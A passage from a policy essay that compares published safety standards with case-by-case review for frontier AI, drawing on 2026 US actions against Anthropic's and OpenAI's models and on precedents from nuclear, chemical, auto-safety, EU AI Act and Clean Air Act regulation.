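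Anthropic might have foreseen the order better if the law had clearly allowed it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the order's weak legal basis. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. He cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but restricted access for foreigners from every country. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

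The main dispute is whether using Fable involves an export. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but they never see the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

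According to the essay, the government will probably answer that a foreign rival could train a copy of a model on its replies to enough questions, a process known as distillation. But the same regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a program in machine-readable form as an export of this kind, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of that laborious work doesn't make sharing the program a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation would make sharing a model's replies one. Anthropic's foreign employees who handle the weights directly, however, probably do receive the technology.

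No judge decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Anthropic's models, sued in federal court on June 23 to have it thrown out (The Next Web, 2026). *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, says the suit ended after access returned. The government can therefore issue a similar order again, and a developer's lawyers still can't say with confidence whether it would be lawful.

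On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, had asked Lutnick what evidence the department had required, whether it had tested every model against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether it had followed the statute's requirements for consulting other agencies and notifying the public. A company that knew the answers could have used them to plan.

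### The review of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still restricted, two White House offices asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic but still misjudged what the government would require. It had been showing the model to the government for a month and thought it might have to release it in stages. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI hadn't expected the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 partners. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) but objected to its becoming "the long-term default".

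CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on July 9. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies. The official cited the June 2 order as a ban on mandatory licensing. But Trump had said only that nothing in one section of that order authorised a licence. The Commerce Department could still require one under a different law, and ten days after the order it did so for Anthropic. A developer that had seen this would reasonably hesitate to treat a White House request as optional.

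| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Imposed a licence requirement, with penalties | Made a request that it describes as voluntary |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access during the restrictions | Nobody at first; approved organisations could use Mythos from June 26 | About 20 partners |
| How long the public waited | 19 days for Fable to return | 13 days after the limited launch |
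| Published test for lifting the restrictions | None | None |

Some of these differences may have been justified. OpenAI hadn't released its model yet, so the government could ask for a delay without taking anything away from existing users. An official also told Axios in June that other models on the market fell below the bar Mythos had set, and that any model reaching it would have to go through the administration. That was effectively a threshold, but no one outside the government knew where it was. OpenAI reported that its new flagship was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark, so the company could guess that its model was close to the threshold.

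Some people defended the summer's approach. The Next Web (2026) summarised their view that a model able to find software flaws or help with biological weapons should be examined closely before release, and that a cooperative review is better than a ban. It also cited Microsoft's Brad Smith, who argued that the United States was now regulating AI without clear rules and leaving companies to negotiate individually.

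### What a standard would have changed

A test that developers had to pass before release would probably not have prevented the June order. Fable had already gone through extensive testing, some of it by the government. Unless the required test included the trick that Amazon's researchers found, Fable would have passed, and officials would have received the same phone call two days after launch. If Anthropic is right that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, a stricter test that allowed none would have avoided the surprise only by keeping every model, including Fable, off the market.

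The government could have promised to leave alone any model that passed. That would have made regulation more predictable for companies, but it would also have required officials to ignore new evidence of danger, however serious. Few people would want that promise for a model that might help someone attack a power grid. Part of the uncertainty in June came from the subject itself, because neither Anthropic nor the government knew beforehand what researchers would find.

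What a standard could have settled is how to respond to such a discovery. Anthropic made the same complaint afterwards, that governments have no agreed way of telling when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

1. How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do.
2. How many different kinds of attack it makes possible.
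3. How little effort it takes to turn into a real attack.
4. How easily other people could find it.

The scale would have focused the June 12 argument on whether weaker models really could do everything in Amazon's report, which both sides could have checked by running those models. If they could, the jailbreak scores very low on the first criterion, added capability. But a list of criteria also needs a rule for combining the scores. Suppose, for illustration, that the jailbreak gets 1 out of 5 for added capability, 2 for breadth, 5 for ease and 4 for how easily others could find it. Adding the scores gives 12 out of 20, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them gives 40 out of 625, which looks trivial. Going by the highest score alone would make it an emergency.

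The Montana court found the same fault in the speed law, which listed the right factors but left each officer to weigh them. To make decisions predictable, the drafters would have to say how the scores combine and what happens at each level. They would also have to decide who does the scoring. A developer has an incentive to score its own jailbreaks low, and Amazon, which reported this one, has conflicting interests because it sells rival models and is a major investor in Anthropic.

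A standard could also have addressed the dispute over whether Anthropic took the warning seriously. Officials thought it hadn't, while Anthropic said it had received no details. If the law had required the government to hand over its evidence and the company to answer within a fixed number of hours, each could have shown whether it had complied.

### What would count as evidence

The June order shows that a company in regular contact with officials can still be taken by surprise, and GPT-5.6 is a milder example. Two cases can't show how often this happens, especially since both made the news and reporters don't write hour-by-hour accounts of models released without government objection.

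The relationship between Anthropic and the administration makes the order even harder to interpret. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how the military could use its models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thought an observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his case for a permanent review agency didn't depend on it. If that suspicion is right, the lesson is about officials who dislike a company, and they could just as well have selectively enforced a published standard against it.

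The order also isn't typical of case-by-case regulation. When the NRC reviews a reactor, the applicant doesn't know the outcome in advance, but it does know which agency will decide and what it has to submit. In June, the government was less than two weeks into a 60-day effort to design its process. The surprise is therefore stronger evidence against improvising than against judging models individually.

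Better evidence would need a separate measurement for each part of predictability. To test foresight, researchers could ask companies and their lawyers, before each decision, for the probability that a model will be released without restrictions, and later score the forecasts with the squared error. Suppose nine models in ten get through. Someone who knows nothing except that rate would say 90 percent every time, for an average score of

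(9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09

where zero is perfect. A published standard makes decisions easier to foresee only if people who have read it score better than 0.09. Without this comparison, a regulator that approves nearly everything will look predictable even if its few refusals are random.

Agreement between officials needs a similar correction, because some of it happens by chance. Researchers could give the same file to two separate teams and see whether they reach the same answer. If each team approves 90 percent of models, they will agree 82 percent of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 85 percent, they have made only about a sixth of the possible improvement over chance, or (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82). Researchers could also have some teams use a few broad standards and others a long checklist, to test whether the Braithwaites' finding applies to AI. For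 the files, they could use the safety arguments that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published and outsiders have reviewed.

Stability is the easiest to measure, because researchers can count how often a requirement changes and measure how much notice companies get. They would have to track what officials demand in practice as well as the published text, since the text alone would make Montana's speed law look very stable. They would also have to record whether the decisions turned out well, because a regulator that refused every model for a decade would get a perfect score on all three measures.

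## Does the process behind a standard produce better decisions?

Regulators of rare disasters seldom learn whether a decision was right, because most unsafe plants also run for years without an accident. People therefore judge decisions partly by how carefully officials made them, and standards seem to have an advantage here. A regulator that writes one standard for 20 plants can spend on it the time that 20 separate reviews would have taken. It can commission studies, publish a draft and give critics months to find mistakes. A trade union that couldn't afford a lawyer at 20 licensing hearings can send one to the single proceeding on the standard.

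A mistake in the standard, however, affects all 20 plants. Suppose officials wrongly approve a dangerous design in 10 percent of individual reviews, and the extra care put into a standard cuts that error rate to 5 percent. Separate reviews then result in two dangerous plants on average, and the standard results in one. But with the standard there is a 5 percent chance that all 20 plants are dangerous. With separate reviews, if mistakes are independent, the chance of even ten dangerous plants is less than one in 100,000. A country that could cope with two dangerous plants but not with 20 might reasonably choose separate reviews, even though they result in twice as many dangerous plants on average.

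In practice the mistakes probably wouldn't be independent. The same officials would use the same textbooks and consultants for each review, and if they all believed something false about a valve, they could approve the same bad valve 20 times.

Regulatory capture raises a similar problem. An industry that controls the drafting of a standard gets lax treatment for all its companies, which is worth more than the single lax licence a company gets by winning over the officials in one review. Industry will therefore spend more to influence a standard, though its opponents also have more reason to take part.

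### Judging a process when nobody can check the result

The 1980 report by Fischhoff and colleagues for the NRC compares three ways of deciding what risk is acceptable: leaving it to professionals, looking to risks society has tolerated before, and using formal analysis, such as weighing costs against benefits. It rates each on seven criteria for a good process. The same criteria can help compare one general proceeding with many individual ones, as in the table's last column, which is not part of the 1980 report.

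| Criterion | What it asks | Effect of deciding once for a whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | Does the process cover the options, consequences and uncertainties that matter? | More time for shared questions, less for what is peculiar to one plant |
| Logically sound | Do the conclusions follow from the evidence? | Critics have one argument to check instead of many |
| Practical | Can people carry it out with the time, money and data they have? | Harder, since drafters need data on plants that don't exist yet |
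| Open to evaluation | Can outsiders see and test the assumptions? | Easier, if the regulator publishes its reasoning |
| Politically acceptable | Will the people affected accept the result? | More of them can take part, but more of them can also object |
| Compatible with institutions | Does it suit the agencies and courts that have to work with it? | Depends on what judges demand of a general rule |
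| Conducive to learning | Will it help people to decide better next time? | Fewer occasions to learn, unless the regulator revises the standard |

None of the three approaches did well on everything. Fischhoff and colleagues concluded that each favours particular interests and solutions, so choosing one is a political decision. They also thought that many disputes depend on how people define the problem at the start, such as which options and harms they consider. Public comment on a finished draft may come too late to change that definition. They also had practical reasons for wanting non-experts involved, because even the best experts may not fully understand a new hazard, and other people may know things the experts don't.

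The policy scholar Giandomenico Majone argued in *Reforming Standard-Setting* (1982) that nobody can judge the content of a safety standard apart from the procedure that produced it. The procedure would hardly matter if everyone agreed on how to measure a good outcome. People can't agree on this for toxic substances, because the harm from low doses is usually too rare to observe, so scientists have to extrapolate from high doses given to animals.

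A small calculation shows how much depends on the extrapolation. Suppose a dose of 100 units causes cancer in one animal in ten, and a regulator wants a risk of one in a million. If risk rises in proportion to dose, the permitted dose D satisfies

0.1 × (D / 100) = 0.000001, so D = 0.001

If risk rises with the square of the dose, it satisfies

0.1 × (D / 100)² = 0.000001, so D ≈ 0.32

Both curves pass through the same observation, yet one permits about 300 times as much exposure as the other. Experiments at several doses would narrow the choice, but very different curves can still fit all the data. *The Logic of Standard-Setting* (Majone, 1983) cites an expert committee's estimate that the choice of curve can change the "virtually safe" dose by a factor of more than 100,000.

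Committees can also disagree about what counts as harm. According to Majone, Western toxicologists started with doses that made people ill and lowered them until they could no longer detect ill effects, because they believed the body can safely absorb some stress. Soviet toxicologists worked up from zero and set the limit below the lowest dose that caused any measurable change, because they wanted to keep the body's defences in reserve. Majone thought neither position unreasonable. Two competent committees could therefore study the same chemical and publish very different limits. An outsider could not tell which limit was right, but could still ask whether each committee had explained its assumptions and tested what would happen if those assumptions were wrong.

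Majone found that standard-setters often failed this test. They didn't examine the quality of their evidence closely, and they reasoned too informally for anyone to reconstruct their reasoning. As a remedy, he pointed to the "paper hearings" that American courts had developed for the EPA's work under the Clean Air Act. The agency had to put its data, methods, outside criticism and replies into an open written record. Critics could challenge its reasoning much as they would at a trial, but without the cost and delay of cross-examining witnesses. Majone thought this had improved the technical quality of decisions, although he offered no measurements.

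A careful procedure can still produce a harmful limit if everyone involved believes in the wrong curve. Majone also warned that demands for conclusive evidence delay action more than they improve it. He preferred voluntary codes that skilled inspectors could interpret to writing every requirement into law after an exhaustive inquiry, because every major hazard is in some sense an exception. Such a system needs incorruptible inspectors, serious penalties, a public willing to trust officials, and workers and managers who care about safety. He reported that many American analysts doubted it would work in the United States. His argument for good procedure therefore applies to individual decisions too. An agency with enough staff could keep an open record for each plant.

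### What one vivid case does to a decision

Officials who decide individual cases learn a lot about each one, which can mislead them when their decision also affects other cases. In *The Trouble with Cases*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010) attribute this to the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Someone who has just heard about a death from a rattlesnake bite will probably overestimate how common such deaths are. Similarly, a judge who has spent months on one dispute may assume that later disputes will resemble it.

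Schauer and Zeckhauser's main example is a libel case from Alabama. In 1960 civil rights leaders placed an advertisement in the New York Times criticising the treatment of demonstrators in Montgomery. The city commissioner in charge of the police sued over mostly trivial errors in it, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The US Supreme Court reversed the award in 1964 and ruled that any public official suing for libel must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Schauer and Zeckhauser accept that this may be a good rule, but they think the court would have written a different one if its case had been more typical, such as a newspaper falsely accusing a local official of stealing money.

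The cases that reach higher courts are also a skewed sample. A tobacco company may settle two dozen lawsuits, accept the verdict in a dozen more, and appeal the one in which the smoker had clear warnings and kept smoking after falling ill. Lawyers for smokers appeal the cases that favor smokers. Publicity adds to the skew. Restaurants all heard about the verdict against McDonald's over a customer's hot-coffee burns, but few would have heard about similar suits that judges dismissed.

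People who write general rules make the same mistake. American legislators have named many laws after individual victims, and they would find it hard to pass one that did nothing about the case that prompted it. A federal gun control law is named after James Brady, President Reagan's press secretary, whom a gunman wounded while trying to kill the president. Most gun control is aimed at professional criminals and domestic violence, which look very different from an assassination attempt. Schauer and Zeckhauser claim that a court always has a particular case in front of it, whereas a rule-maker can avoid being guided by one. They don't conclude that general rules are better than litigation.

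This matters for frontier AI because the June 2026 order against Anthropic followed a single report of one way to bypass a model's safeguards. Officials drafting a standard that week would have had the same report in mind, but they could have collected other jailbreaks and checked whether this one was typical, which is difficult to do in an afternoon. Schauer and Zeckhauser acknowledge the irony that their own evidence consists of striking examples, so it shows how the distortion happens better than it shows how often.

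An appendix to their chapter gives a reason to doubt that individual decisions will produce a clear rule. In its simulation, courts always agree on the facts, and a case is settled in advance only if an earlier one decides it beyond argument. For example, a defendant will lose if their conduct was at least as bad in every respect as conduct that a court has already punished. When cases differed in only one respect, 100 earlier decisions left fewer than 2 percent of new cases unsettled. The figure was over 20 percent with two respects and almost half with three. With ten, earlier decisions settled none of 1,000 simulated cases.

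Real courts can do better, because judges give reasons that apply to other cases, and lawyers can often predict how a court will decide a close case. But frontier models differ in far more than three respects, and a regulator won't see 100 of them for some time. Fischhoff and colleagues hoped that agencies would build up dependable precedents. To do this for AI models, an agency would probably have to state which features matter and how much, which amounts to writing a standard.

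### Formulas against expert judgement

Psychologists have tested more directly whether people decide better case by case or by a fixed formula. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues combined the results of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Each study compared experts with a formula at predicting or diagnosing the same thing, such as an illness or how well a student would do. The experts weighed the information in their heads, while the formula combined it the same way every time.

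The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than the experts on average. Depending on how Grove and colleagues analysed the data, formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies and experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equal. Experience didn't remove the formulas' advantage, and experts did relatively worse when they had interviewed the person. The interview finding fits Schauer and Zeckhauser's worry about vivid details, although an interview differs in many ways from a lawsuit.

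These studies tested predictions of outcomes that someone had already chosen and that researchers could check afterwards. They did not test policy decisions. No formula can determine how much risk of a cyberattack is worth accepting for a more useful model. A formula also needs a record of similar cases, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes. A regulator could easily write a guess as an equation and mistake it for evidence.

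The results do apply to smaller questions within a safety review. For example, Anthropic and other companies began drafting a jailbreak scale. Experts could score each criterion on it and then combine the scores with a fixed formula, because the studies found that formulas did better at that step. Companies report jailbreaks often enough that researchers could later check whether high scores had predicted real attacks.

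### Two court rulings on workplace chemicals

The history of American limits on workplace chemicals shows what happens when a court demands a better process. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety regulator, tried to cut the limit on benzene, which causes leukaemia, from ten parts per million of workplace air to one. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe and chose the lowest level it considered feasible, without first establishing how dangerous exposure at the existing limit was.

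The Supreme Court threw out the new limit in 1980. *A Review of Some Normative and Conceptual Issues in Occupational Safety* (MacCarthy, 1982) summarises the ruling as requiring OSHA to find a significant risk before it lowers a limit. A year later, in a case about cotton dust, the court upheld OSHA's policy of setting limits at the lowest feasible level. The agency therefore had to show that a risk was significant, but not that the benefits of a limit exceeded its costs.

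The word "significant" doesn't specify whose risk counts. MacCarthy points out that a one-in-a-thousand chance of death is the same for each worker however many people face it, but across a million workers it means about 1,000 deaths. He thought describing hazards only as individual risks implicitly favours private choice over public action. Fischhoff and colleagues thought this kind of definition could settle a dispute before anyone looked at the evidence.

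OSHA issued a new benzene standard in 1987, this time with numerical estimates of how many workers would die at different exposures. The limit was again one part per million. The 1987 standard was better by Majone's test because outsiders could check the reasoning behind it, but workers exposed to benzene had waited seven years for the same limit.

To speed things up, OSHA next set limits for 428 substances in one proceeding in 1989, basing many of them on values recommended by an association of industrial hygienists. A federal appeals court struck down the whole set in 1992. The judges accepted that OSHA could handle many substances together, but said it still had to show for each one that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that industry could meet the new limit. OSHA had explained many of the limits only briefly. After the ruling, most limits went back to their pre-1989 levels,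 many of which dated from the 1960s.

This was formally a general proceeding, but each substance got the hurried treatment that critics associate with case-by-case decisions. One long proceeding doesn't guarantee careful analysis if officials have to settle hundreds of separate questions in it. A law that listed tests for every known danger from AI could have the same problem.

The court's demand was reasonable for any one chemical, but applying it to all 428 meant very long delays. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to issue a standard. If the agency worked on ten substances at a time and each took seven years, all 428 would take about 300 years. The 1989 limits surely included mistakes, but so did the old ones, and the court required a detailed justification only for changing them. An agency can satisfy every requirement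 of good procedure and still protect fewer people than a cruder process would have.

### From car standards to recalls

Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst's *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) describes how American car safety regulators responded to similar pressure by changing methods. In 1966 Congress created what became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and told it to write standards that would make all new cars safer. In the early 1970s the agency tried to require passive restraints, such as airbags, which protect people without any action on their part. A court sent that standard back in 1972, partly because the agency hadn't specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for manufacturers to know whether their cars would pass.

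By the mid-1970s the agency was issuing few important new standards and relied increasingly on recalls, which require a manufacturer to notify owners and repair a defect in cars it has already sold. Judges were much more willing to support recalls, because the agency could point to a part that kept breaking. To defend a standard, it had to justify predictions about technology, costs and injuries across the whole industry.

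Mashaw and Harfst thought the shift from standards to recalls was a poor trade for safety. Most crashes aren't caused by defects in the car, and many owners never bring a recalled car in for repair. Standards that require seat belts or collapsible steering columns protect people whatever caused the crash. Mashaw and Harfst attributed the shift largely to American legal culture, in which judges are comfortable with individual fault and suspicious of general plans. In the terms of Fischhoff and colleagues, recalls were more compatible with existing institutions, but standards were more comprehensive.

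Courts were only one cause. In 1974, after drivers complained bitterly, Congress banned the agency from requiring a device that kept a car from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. The agency had also issued many of the easier standards by then. Still, the same thing could happen to an AI regulator with both powers. If judges examine each general standard for years but quickly uphold orders against individual models, officials will tend to rely on orders, whether or not the orders prevent more harm.

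### Europe's AI standards

The European Union has tried to get wide participation by handing much of the drafting to outside organisations. Its AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves the details to technical standards. The Act presumes that a company following an officially recognised standard meets the corresponding duties. CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations that bring together 34 national standards bodies, write the standards, according to Euronews (2025). They set up a joint committee on AI in 2021.

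The work has run very late. This timeline draws mainly on the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing on when the law takes effect, and on White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The European Commission asked for the standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | With that deadline missed, the Commission extended it to August 2025 |
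| October 2025 | With the second deadline missed too, CEN and CENELEC adopted a faster procedure and aimed for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | An amending law postponed the main duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and set August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| October 2026 | The first standard appeared, and the others were still in development |

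Lawmakers gave the missing standards as one reason for the postponement. Following the standards is voluntary, so companies could have shown in some other way that they met the Act's duties. Lawmakers still chose to wait, which left the public without most of the Act's protections against high-risk systems for at least another 16 months.

In *What happened*, Smith attributes the delay to complexity, limited resources, requirements that no existing international standard covered, and the need for agreement in one of the largest and most diverse committees in the history of European standard-setting. Wide participation was supposed to be a strength of the process, but it also slowed it down.

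To catch up, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts. The ordinary working groups would then give final comments on each draft before a public consultation. If the response was favourable, the organisations would skip the usual final vote and save any comments for the next version. They might therefore publish a mistake that someone had pointed out during the consultation. CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary and said the process remained open. But they saved time by cutting the scrutiny that is meant to justify making a general decision slowly.

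People also disagree about who controls the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that people representing corporate interests made up 56 percent of the AI experts in France's standards body, 50 percent in Britain's and 58 percent in the Netherlands' (Euronews, 2025). These figures cover only three national bodies and don't show who won arguments in the joint committee. Companies know a lot about their own systems, so a committee without them would probably write worse standards. The European Commission (2025) replied that consumer, trade union, children's rights and equality groups were taking part much more than they do for other product safety laws.

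Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. Drafts in progress are confidential, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, a trade union confederation that takes part in the process. A campaign group asked the European Commission for the experts' affiliations and for one working group's minutes. The Commission told the group that it held no documents showing the affiliations and didn't receive the minutes directly, according to its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. Yet the Commission requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have achieved appropriate representation, and without the affiliations it has little means of checking those reports. In November 2026 the Ombudsman called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of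 EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission does have some control. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It can refuse to recognise a finished standard, and member states or the European Parliament can object to one afterwards. But the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere in the technical content as long as a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the law. These checks should catch a standard that contradicts the Act. They are less useful where the Act leaves a choice open, such as how to measure whether a hiring system is accurate enough, and those choices can determine how much protection people get.

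Ingenieros.es reports in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* that the first standard covers quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work. The chair of the joint committee, Sebastian Hallensleben, had already conceded to the campaign group that standards bodies tend to focus more on process than results. He said a system could carry the official safety mark and still discriminate. Majone's argument supports judging regulators by their procedures when nobody can measure the results. It gives much less support to judging an AI system that way, because researchers can test a hiring system for bias.

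By October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, including frontier models. It relies on a code of practice, which doesn't bring the same presumption of compliance. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) argues that AI standards should come from flexible processes with many participants and should differ between industries. Separate standards could let work on medical AI go ahead without waiting for agreement on hiring tools. But they would also need more committees, and a trade union or consumer group with one AI expert can't sit on all of them, while a large technology company probably can. Publishing the experts' affiliations would at least show which committees had company experts but none from unions or consumer groups, and would take far less time than adding participants.

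## What standards do for policymakers as symbols

The European Union adopted its duties for high-risk AI in 2024, but most companies won't have to meet the main ones before December 2027. Lawmakers already get some of the benefit of passing them, because they can tell voters that they acted. Every safety standard has some effects that begin when officials announce it, even if no one ever enforces it.

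Announcing a standard shows that the government takes a problem seriously enough to spend staff time and political effort on it. It can also express a public value. When the NRC matched radiation workers' risk to the risk in other industries, it committed the government to the view that nobody should have to accept extra danger because they work with radiation.

Fischhoff thought a clearly stated level of risk would also let members of the public judge how well the government was protecting them without having to understand the technical details. Publishing standards also exposes inconsistencies that people can use to embarrass officials. Baram, in *Use of Comparative Risk Methods in Regulatory and Common Law*, noted that different American agencies set different limits for the same toxic chemical, which gave their decisions "an aura of arbitrariness".

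A fixed standard gives officials a principle to cite when a decision is unpopular. An official who closes a factory that employs half a town, or refuses to close one that the neighbours fear, can say that the same limit applies to everyone. Without a standard, the official seems to be making a personal choice between some people's jobs and other people's health.

Some evidence suggests that a law can change behaviour even when the penalty for breaking it is tiny. The economist Patricia Funk studied Swiss cantons that had fined people a token sum for not voting in *Is There an Expressive Function of Law?* (2007). When cantons abolished the duty to vote, turnout fell significantly, although the fine had been too small to matter to most people. But voting takes little effort, and most citizens already think they ought to do it. A company that would lose a large sale by delaying a product is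 less likely to respond to a law with only a token penalty.

### Edelman's objection

The political scientist Murray Edelman argued in *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964) that a reassuring law can leave people less protected than they think. In his account, a large, unorganised public becomes alarmed about something, such as the power of monopolies, and legislators pass a law against it. Most people can't follow how an agency then applies the law, but they see that the government has acted, feel reassured and turn to other things. The regulated companies have much more at stake, so they keep paying attention and persuade the agency to apply the law in ways that suit them.

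Edelman drew on the history of American economic regulation, including antitrust law and the rules for railways and utilities. He thought the laws that attracted the most publicity often did the least to change who got what. This can happen without anyone lying, because legislators may believe in the law and officials may think each allowance they make is reasonable.

His thesis is hard to test because people also stop complaining when a problem gets better. To support it, researchers would have to show that demand for protection fell while the hazard stayed about the same. The thesis also doesn't account for organised critics' ability to go to court over an unkept promise.

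### A promise too strict to carry out

In 1970, Congress made a very strong promise about hazardous air pollutants in Section 112 of the Clean Air Act. These were pollutants that could cause death or serious illness and that the national limits on common pollutants didn't cover. The EPA had to list them. Once it listed one, it had 180 days to propose an emission standard and another 180 to make it final. The standard had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health", and the section didn't mention cost.

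This caused trouble with substances that cause cancer. If no dose is entirely safe, an ample margin of safety seems to require no emissions at all, which for some substances would have meant closing whole industries. The EPA didn't want to do that, and Congress probably didn't want it to either. Congress had left the agency free to decide which pollutants to list, although Baram notes that another part of the Act named a few for it to consider, including arsenic and cadmium. The easiest way for the EPA to avoid an impossible standard was not to list the pollutant.

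By 1990 the EPA had listed eight pollutants and set standards for seven: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, radionuclides and inorganic arsenic. It hadn't issued a standard for the eighth, coke oven emissions.

In *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), the legal scholar John Dwyer called the section symbolic because Congress had ignored the political and administrative obstacles that would have kept it from being carried out as written. Legislators could vote to protect health and oppose trading lives for money, while leaving the EPA to make that trade. Edelman's symbolic laws fail because companies weaken them after the public stops watching, but in Dwyer's account the law's strictness was enough to make the agency hold back.

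Dwyer also thought such laws make compromise harder. Environmental groups had little reason to accept a partial cut when the statute promised safety, and companies had strong reason to fight a listing that might close them down. An official who openly weighed preventing cancer against the cost would have been admitting to disregarding the law.

### The vinyl chloride ruling

The dispute over vinyl chloride finally forced that discussion. Manufacturers use the gas to make PVC plastic, and it causes a rare liver cancer. In 1976 the EPA set a limit based on the best available control technology instead of banning emissions. It proposed a stricter limit a year later but withdrew the proposal in 1985. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that if the agency couldn't identify a safe level, it had to require zero emissions.

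In 1987 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected both positions. Safe did not mean free of risk, the judges said, so the EPA didn't have to demand zero. But it couldn't rely on cost and technology alone either. It had to decide in two steps:

1. Determine what level of risk is acceptable, looking only at health.
2. Decide how much further to cut emissions to give an ample margin of safety, at which point it may consider cost and feasibility.

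The court's first step sets the acceptable level, so the second step doesn't help a plant that can't reach that level at any reasonable price. Fischhoff pointed out that this procedure conflicted with a presidential order requiring agencies to weigh the total costs and benefits of major rules. An agency following the court had to ignore, in the first step, whatever society gained from cheaper production.

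The EPA now had to say what risk was acceptable, which it had avoided doing for 17 years. In 1988 it asked for comments on four approaches to benzene emissions, ranging from case-by-case judgement to a fixed limit of one in a million on the lifetime risk of the most exposed person. The following year it chose an approach between these two. It would presume that a lifetime risk of up to about one in 10,000 for that person was acceptable, and would try to keep as many people as possible below a risk of about one in a million.

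The ruling counts partly against Edelman. Because Congress had written its promise into a statute, an organised group could still enforce some of it long after most voters had forgotten it. But few members of the public could have brought that case, and the law protected people from very few pollutants in the meantime.

### What Congress changed in 1990

Congress rewrote the section in 1990 and took most of the choices that had stalled it away from the EPA.

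| | Section 112 from 1970 | Section 112 from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the pollutants | The EPA | Congress, which listed 189 |
| What set the first limits | An ample margin of safety | What the best-controlled plants already achieved |
| When safety came in | At once | About eight years later, when the EPA had to check whether the remaining risk justified further cuts |
| What happened if the EPA was late | Critics could sue | Critics could sue, and after another 18 months plants had to apply for individual limits |
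| Results | Standards for seven pollutants in 20 years | About 96 standards, covering 174 kinds of industrial source, by the mid-2000s |

For existing plants in a large industry, the new limit had to be at least as strict as the average of the cleanest 12 percent, or six plants in an industry of 50. The EPA could find out what those six emitted without first settling how many cancers each pollutant caused, and the owners of the other 44 couldn't easily claim that the limit was impossible to meet.

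A rough calculation shows why a weaker promise can protect more people. If all 189 pollutants did equal harm, eliminating seven would prevent as much harm as cutting all of them by 7/189, or 3.7 percent. The seven included some of the most dangerous, so the real break-even figure would be higher, but the new limits often required much larger cuts than that. The EPA also finished late under the new law, but Congress had made delay less attractive because case-by-case limits would apply if the agency did nothing.

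### The nuclear safety goals

The NRC's attempt to say how safe reactors should be was much more modest. The commission began work on it in 1980, after the accident at Three Mile Island, and adopted its safety goals in 1986. The first of its two qualitative goals was that people near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health. The second was that the risk to society should be no greater than that of other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

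The commission then put numbers on them. A plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden accidental death that people nearby already faced, and no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying from cancer. At the time, Americans had a yearly risk of about 5 in 10,000 of dying in an accident and about 2 in 1,000 of dying of cancer, so the limits worked out as

0.001 × 0.0005 = 0.0000005, or one in two million a year, for sudden deaths

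0.001 × 0.002 = 0.000002, or one in 500,000 a year, for cancer deaths

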